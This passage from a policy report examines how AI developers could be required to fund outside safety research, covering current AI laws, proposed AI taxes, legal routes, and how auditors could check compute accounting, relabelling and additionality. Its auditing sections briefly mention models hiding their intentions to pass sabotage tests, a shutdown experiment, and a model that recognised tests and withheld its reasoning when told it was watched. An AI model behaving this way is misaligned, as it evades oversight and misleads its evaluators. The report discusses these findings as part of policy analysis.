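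Nuclear power stations can't move abroad, and an online casino needs a British licence to take bets from people in Britain. AI developers, however, can do their research in one country and sell the results in another, so they could avoid a levy on research by moving it. Charging them on local sales would help with this, but one country's levy would still pay for safety research that every developer could read, just as Italian companies' payments helped haemophilia patients everywhere. These shared benefits are a reason to want other countries to join, but only a weak reason for a country not to introduce a levy alone.

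None of these four charges gives researchers access to anything a company keeps secret. Italian doctors could compare two clotting proteins without seeing inside either factory, but outsiders often can't study a closed AI model properly without its developer's help. The levies are good precedents for requiring money, but the separate part of the Digital Services Act that lets researchers apply for platforms' data is a better precedent for requiring access.

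### What AI law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires developers to fund outside safety research or supply chips for it. The laws mostly require developers to manage the risks from their own models and tell others what they are doing.

| Law or agreement | Main duties | Closest thing to a contribution |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Free model access for some outside evaluators |
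| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents | A plan for a public computing cluster |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Payments towards the law's administration |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Transparency and safety duties | Payments towards the law's administration |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, a compliance team, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | The auditor |

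The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to contribute to outside safety research. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to examine a model on its behalf and require the developer to give them access. These experts work for the Commission, so a university can't use this power to pursue its own questions.

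The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards, and not to retaliate when evaluators publish their findings. This access is a contribution in kind, but signing is optional, the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and "adequate" is open to interpretation. The access is also meant for finding risks in a particular model, so a researcher with a more general question might not qualify.

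California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they could comply by reporting that none were. The law also provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could help researchers who lack chips. The consortium can't start until the legislature funds it, and developers don't have to contribute anything.

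New York and Illinois make large developers pay, but only for the cost of administering their AI laws. Legislators in either state could add a research budget to the costs that developers share. Each state already has a list of payers and a duty to collect from them, though legislators would still need to define each developer's share.

An audit can't replace outside research, even when the developer pays for the audit. Suppose a developer promises to test whether its model would sabotage the company's work. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and reported the result honestly. But an auditor with a fixed checklist probably can't determine whether a clever model could pass the test while hiding its intentions, which is a research question. The White House Accord therefore provides for useful checks but doesn't support the research needed to make them reliable.

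### Proposals to tax AI for other purposes

American politicians have put forward several plans for raising money from AI companies, mostly to compensate workers or share the wealth.

Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill would give the government half the shares of large AI companies. It would let Congress spend up to 5 percent of the shares' value each year, minus administrative costs, on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care, education and housing, but it doesn't list safety research. If the government held half of a company worth $1 trillion, 5 percent would be $25 billion a year. The bill doesn't require the government to sell shares to pay for this, so the cash would have to come from dividends or elsewhere. A developer making a loss is unlikely to pay dividends.

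The shares could still help outside researchers. A public commission would vote the shares and appoint company directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit and press a developer to open its models to universities. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competition between companies, which might make it harder to impose the same research contribution on all of them.

Ownership would also give the government a reason to dislike findings that hurt the companies. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warns that a government can't regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them. If a safety study delayed a model and cut the company's value by $10 billion, the public fund would lose $5 billion.

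A House bill would tax either the value of tokens or revenue from AI services, whichever raised more. The rates would start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue, then rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Legislators can tie a tax to unemployment because the government publishes the unemployment rate every month. No such number exists for the danger from AI, so a research levy would need either a fixed rate or people to adjust it regularly.

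Dario Amodei has also suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $489 million. Reserving a twentieth of that for outside safety research would have provided about $24 million, nearly as much as developers' announced gifts since 2023. Using one tax to fund both safety research and support for unemployed workers would avoid creating a second tax, but researchers would have to compete with those workers for the money and would probably lose.

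In Europe, the French developer Mistral has proposed a levy on AI companies' revenue to support culture. The levy wouldn't fund safety research, but an AI company's support for it makes it harder to claim that revenue levies are unworkable.

#### Tax credits and penalties for safety

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan has four parts, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*: tax credits for companies' safety research, credits for customers who buy safe AI, rising tax penalties for companies that don't comply, and public safety research paid for with the penalties.

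The tax credits for companies would reduce the cost of safety research. With a 20% credit, for example, a $10 million study would cost a developer $8 million. But the developer could use its own staff for the study instead of outside researchers, and a company with no taxable profit would gain nothing immediately unless the government paid the credit in cash. The credits for customers might reward safer products if somebody could decide which products were safe, but that depends on the kind of independent testing the plan is supposed to fund.

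Penalties are an unreliable source of money for research. Suppose they raise $500 million in the first year and companies then start to comply. The policy would have worked, but the research fund's income would fall to almost nothing just after universities had hired people. Penalty money would be better for one-off purchases such as chips, or for an endowment that pays out a little each year, than for salaries, which need a steadier source.

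### Legal routes to a contribution

#### A tax or a fee

A legislature can use a *tax* to raise money for almost any public purpose, including research that doesn't benefit the companies that pay. Taxes are politically difficult, though, because EU tax laws normally need the agreement of all 27 member states, and in the United States, Congress could redirect the money later. The Sanders bill shows that a tax doesn't have to be in cash, so a legislature could in principle accept chip time.

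A *fee* is usually easier to adopt, because it covers the cost of a service or of regulating whoever pays it. Research on how to test frontier models could plausibly count as a cost of regulating them, but a ten-year project on the theory of alignment probably couldn't.

In 1997 California's Supreme Court upheld a charge on companies linked to lead pollution as a fee rather than a tax. The charge paid for screening and follow-up care for exposed children. The state's voters narrowed the definition of a fee in 2010, so a similar charge on AI developers might now count as a tax, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature.

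#### A licence condition

A government that licenses an industry can make payment a condition of operating. This is the strongest form of enforcement, since a company that loses its licence has to close. A licence could also cover access, for example by requiring a developer to host a minimum number of outside projects. But neither the EU nor the United States licenses frontier developers, and creating a licensing system just to collect money for research would be excessive. A licence condition also achieves little if it doesn't specify an amount, as Britain's old gambling rules showed.

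#### A procurement condition

When a government buys AI services, it can require the seller to support outside research, starting with its next contract and without a new tax. The condition only binds companies that want the government's business, and they will refuse it if it costs them more than that business is worth. Suppose a developer with revenue of $65 billion sells $200 million of services to a government each year. If the government asked for 1 percent of total revenue, or $650 million, the developer would stop selling to it. The developer would be much more likely to agree to give vetted researchers safe access to a model.

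#### A contract

A developer can also sign a contract with a university, a charity or a public body. Unlike a pledge, a contract allows the recipient to sue if the developer doesn't deliver. Contracts can also protect the payer. American power companies had contracts with the government for the removal of their nuclear waste, and won billions of dollars in damages when the government failed to collect it.

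A contract can specify details that would be clumsy to write into a statute, such as which chips a university gets and when. Its main limitation is that signing is voluntary, so it can't bind a developer that would rather let its rivals pay.

The best way to secure a lasting contribution would be a statute that taxes AI developers to fund research and separately requires them to give researchers access. Contracts that lasted until the statute took effect could support researchers in the meantime. Britain similarly told gambling companies to keep donating until its levy began.

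## Checking that a contribution is real

A developer can meet a legal duty to contribute without adding any safety research. To rule that out, an auditor has to check whether the developer delivered the money or chips, whether researchers used them for safety work, whether that work would have happened anyway, and whether outsiders could use them as they chose. OpenAI has never published enough for anyone outside the company to tell even whether it delivered on its 20 percent pledge.

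### Delivery

Money is the easiest contribution to trace, because the payment appears in both the developer's and the recipient's bank records. An auditor can check a loan of chips by comparing the two sides' usage logs. Suppose a developer reports lending a university a thousand chips for a month, or 720,000 chip-hours, but the university logged only 600,000 because the developer took chips back whenever its customers needed them. The auditor should count 600,000 chip-hours.

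An auditor also has to check the developer's use of compute if the law bases its charge on compute or sets a minimum for in-house safety work. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could require cloud providers and developers to report the compute they use for training, and could keep an international register of AI chips. A cloud provider's bill is especially useful evidence because the developer can't edit it.

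*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of every job it runs. Each entry would include the chip-hours (96,000 for a research job in the paper's example), the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. The company would then sort the jobs into categories, adjust for the speed of different chips and publish the totals.

Because the database has to cover everything, an auditor can compare it with the number of chips the company has. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. Suppose its database accounts for only 800 million. Idle or broken chips may explain some of the missing 76 million, but the gap is larger than a 5 percent safety share, which would be about 44 million.

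Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to tell whether capability research takes 66 percent of compute or 20 percent, the figures in their two sample disclosures. But if they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than a 5 percent safety minimum.

Cloud providers can also tell whether a job is training or inference without reading the customer's data, according to research that Gan cites. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while serving customers involves many short, separate jobs. Sastry and colleagues propose ways of monitoring jobs without exposing their contents, but warn that compute monitoring in general could leak trade secrets and threaten people's privacy.

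Distinguishing training from inference can help catch a developer that passes off a training run as serving customers, but it doesn't identify safety research, which uses both. Palisade's shutdown experiment used only inference, while the Betley team had to retrain its models. The line between training and inference has also blurred, because some training methods have a model write many answers and then learn from the best ones. When AI agents do a company's research, much of that research is inference too. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research at Anthropic at any one time in August.

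### What counts as safety research

An auditor can't tell a computing job's purpose from the chips it runs on, so the rule has to define safety research. Three kinds of work show how much depends on the definition.

Training models to follow instructions makes them less likely to do things their users don't want, and it also makes them much better products. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size.

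*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model. Soligo, Turner and colleagues used it to find and remove a pattern behind bad behaviour in Qwen. Engineers could use the same methods to find which parts of a model are useful and build a cheaper one.

*Automated red-teaming* uses one AI model to search for prompts that make another misbehave. Most people would count inventing a better search method as safety research, but running the search before every release is closer to ordinary product testing. The failures it finds can help make the product more reliable.

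Suppose a narrow definition counts only work that is meant mainly to prevent serious harm and that the developer doesn't need in order to sell its product, while a broad definition counts anything that makes harm less likely. The table applies both definitions to an imaginary developer, with all figures given as percentages of its research compute.

| Work | Compute used | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
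|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of whether models deceive their testers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training models to follow instructions | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Interpretability, half of it about harmful behaviour | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Automated red-teaming, a third of it on new methods | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reported safety share | | 4 | 16 |

Under a rule that required 5 percent, this developer would either fall short or report more than three times the required amount with the same use of chips, depending on what it counted. Most of the difference comes from instruction-following, so a law should state whether that counts.

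In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) drafted a definition of capability research for use in limiting it. They would count doubtful cases as capability research, because it is worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include work that doesn't. They would also pay little attention to activities that use little compute. Their definition exempts "narrow safety activities", but they would drop this exemption if it proved too hard to judge.

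Their treatment of doubtful cases would also suit a contribution rule. Developers would get no credit for some useful work, but they have commercial reasons to do much of it anyway, such as work on instruction-following.

A job with the wrong label could matter a great deal even if it uses fairly few chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) points out that some kinds of training, such as recent methods for teaching models to reason, improve a model more per unit of compute than others. A modest side effect on capability is easier to accept, and in Gan's model it barely raised the risk of catastrophe.

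### How Anthropic arrived at 6 percent

Anthropic's estimate of its own safety share is a useful example of such accounts today. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, the company estimated how much of the compute it used for AI research in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety, using what Gan calls best-effort labels. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what Anthropic counted. Soni reports that when work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability research, and therefore called its figures conservative.

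The safety share of AI-run research was about 12 percent, twice the overall figure. The overall share can therefore change when AI runs more or less of the research, without anyone deciding to do more safety work. If AI-run research used a quarter of the research compute, the safety share of the rest was about 4 percent. If AI-run research then grew to 40 percent of the compute and neither share changed, the overall figure would rise from 6 to 7.2 percent.

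A single week may also not be typical of the year. If a developer spent 6 percent on safety in the 12 weeks around its releases and 3 percent in the other 40, it would average 3.7 percent for the year. A company that could choose the week could report almost any figure between 3 and 6 percent.

People who repeat the estimate can also lose track of what it is a percentage of. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), describes it as 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring". A reader who applied 12 percent to all of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 would get about $1.1 billion, nearly three times the rough estimate of $390 million given earlier.

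Anthropic acknowledged some of these limits. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports the company's caveats that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, and that the industry has no standard method for such measurements. Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* calls for clear standards even for the simpler job of counting training compute.

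An account that an auditor could check would need to:

- cover the whole year and every job, so that the categories add up to the company's total compute;
- use a published definition, including a rule for mixed work;
- have researchers label each job when they start it, before anyone knows what the company needs to report;
- state salaries and other spending on safety separately from compute.

The auditor could check a sample of entries instead of reading them all. Suppose a company reports that 6 percent of its compute goes to safety, and the auditor draws 400 of the jobs labelled as safety, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its size. If 60 of them aren't safety work, an estimated 15 percent of the claimed compute doesn't count. The best estimate of the safety share is then 5.1 percent, with a sampling margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. The evaluators Anthropic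 plans to bring into the company could do this kind of check, since it has promised them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and wants them to monitor these measurements.

### Additionality

Even perfect labels can't show whether a contribution pays for anything new. Suppose a developer already spends $150 million a year on safety research when a law requires it to contribute $100 million, some of which it may spend in-house. It relabels $60 million of its existing work as part of the contribution, spends $40 million on new research, and cuts its own safety team's budget by $20 million. It now spends $170 million in total (150 + 40 − 20), so the law has added $20 million. An auditor who checked only that the money was delivered and how it was used would still approve the full $100 million.

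The true figure could be worse if the developer is growing fast. It might have raised its safety spending to $180 million without the law, in which case it is now spending $10 million less than it would have. Nobody can observe what a company would otherwise have done, so the auditor needs a baseline. Last year's spending is too low for a growing company, and a share of research spending works better. If the developer used to put 5 percent of its research spending into safety and now spends $3.6 billion on research, its baseline is $180 million. The share should be an average over several years, because a developer that expected the law could cut its safety work in the year that set the baseline.

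Additionality is especially hard to check for compute. When a company runs everything from one pool of chips, as Anthropic does, those it lends to a university could come from customers, capability research or its own safety team, and the delivery records would look the same in each case. An auditor would have to see how much compute the safety team received before and after the loan.

A contribution can make a lot of new research possible even if the developer gives up little. Gan notes that Anthropic warns in its share filing that its leased equipment may not suit its needs if they change. Lending researchers chips that would otherwise be idle is a small sacrifice, but the research is just as new. An auditor checking additionality should therefore ask what researchers can now do that they couldn't before. The developer's sacrifice is a question for whoever decides how much it should contribute.

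### Freedom to use it

Outsiders may receive something new and still have little say in how they use it. Anthropic ran a pilot in which outside partners could study conversations with Claude through a tool called Anthropic Insights. Each partner submitted research questions and settings for the tool, and Anthropic's staff helped revise the settings over a few rounds. The company also did a legal review and checked the output by hand. The partners received only aggregated results and never saw a conversation.

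These steps are reasonable ways to protect users' privacy. They also give a developer several chances to steer a project away from an awkward question, and an auditor who only counted the projects wouldn't notice. The auditor would do better to compare the original proposals with the final ones, ask for a list of the results that the developer withheld and its reasons, and interview the researchers in confidence, including those whose proposals the developer turned down.

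### Ways to catch relabelling

The table shows how each of the four main remedies would deal with the developer that relabelled $60 million of its own work and cut its safety team by $20 million.

| Remedy | The $60 million of old work | The $20 million cut | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public definition and list of eligible work | Rejects it only if it isn't safety research | Misses it | New topics have to wait for a revision |
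| Outside auditors | Can find it in old budgets | Can find it | Depends on what the developer lets them see |
| Reporting by project | Start dates give it away | Misses it unless cancelled projects also appear | Reveals research plans to rivals |
| Counting only what outsiders receive | Excludes it | Misses it | Ignores the developer's own safety work |

Auditing is the only remedy that deals with both problems, and there is some evidence that outside reviewers will disagree with a developer. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its current models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but they judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this.

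Outside reviewers may have little control over the evidence they see. A METR evaluator wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, for a report on the risk of losing control of AI, the team had to show how each question it asked the companies was relevant to that risk. It couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff vetted the answers, and the companies could redact what they liked. An auditor working under those rules could hardly find $60 million of relabelled work, because the developer would be choosing the evidence. The law should let the auditor choose which records to examine, and someone other than the developer should appoint the auditor.

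Employees often know what a project is really for. The AI Futures Project suggests that if penalties for cheating were harsh, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. That seems optimistic for mixed research, where colleagues may honestly disagree about its purpose, but these measures would make deliberate relabelling much riskier.

The best starting point is to count only what outsiders receive, because this removes most of the argument over labels. The developer in the example would have to hand over the full $100 million. If it still cut its own team's budget by $20 million, total spending on safety research would rise by $80 million. If it cut the budget by the full $100 million, the total wouldn't rise, though more of the work would be independent. Some checking would still be needed, since a developer could pay a contractor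 to test its products and call the contractor an outside researcher. Reports listing each recipient, the start date and who chose the question would reveal most of these cases, and an auditor could focus on the rest and on cuts to the in-house team.

### Spending and results

Under a fixed share, a developer gets credit for spending whether or not the research is good. It could use all its safety compute on one huge experiment that taught nobody anything, and an auditor would have to approve it. An alternative is to measure results, perhaps by lowering the contribution required of a developer whose models become safer.

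Safety measurements aren't good enough to show whether a contribution is real. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that existing safety tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce. Scores can change with the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question. A model that refused to discuss suicide at all would do well on a test that counted refusals, but it would fail users who needed help. If $100 million depended on the score, developers would have a strong reason to train for the test.

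Models may also behave differently when tested. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in which the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When the testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. A reward for good test results could therefore go to the developer whose model was best at recognising tests.

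Measuring the research itself, say by counting papers, would encourage researchers to split one finding into five papers and to avoid difficult questions that might take three years and lead nowhere. A study showing that a popular safety method doesn't work can be as valuable as a new method, just as the Italian drug trials with negative results were valuable to patients.

Paying for results works better when someone can check them directly. For example, an organiser could train a hidden fault into a model and pay whichever team found it. That would suit part of a research fund. For the rest, it makes more sense to base the payment on the developer's size and let the fund's reviewers use past results to decide which researchers get another grant. Researchers whose project was weak would then lose further funding, but the developer would still owe the same amount.
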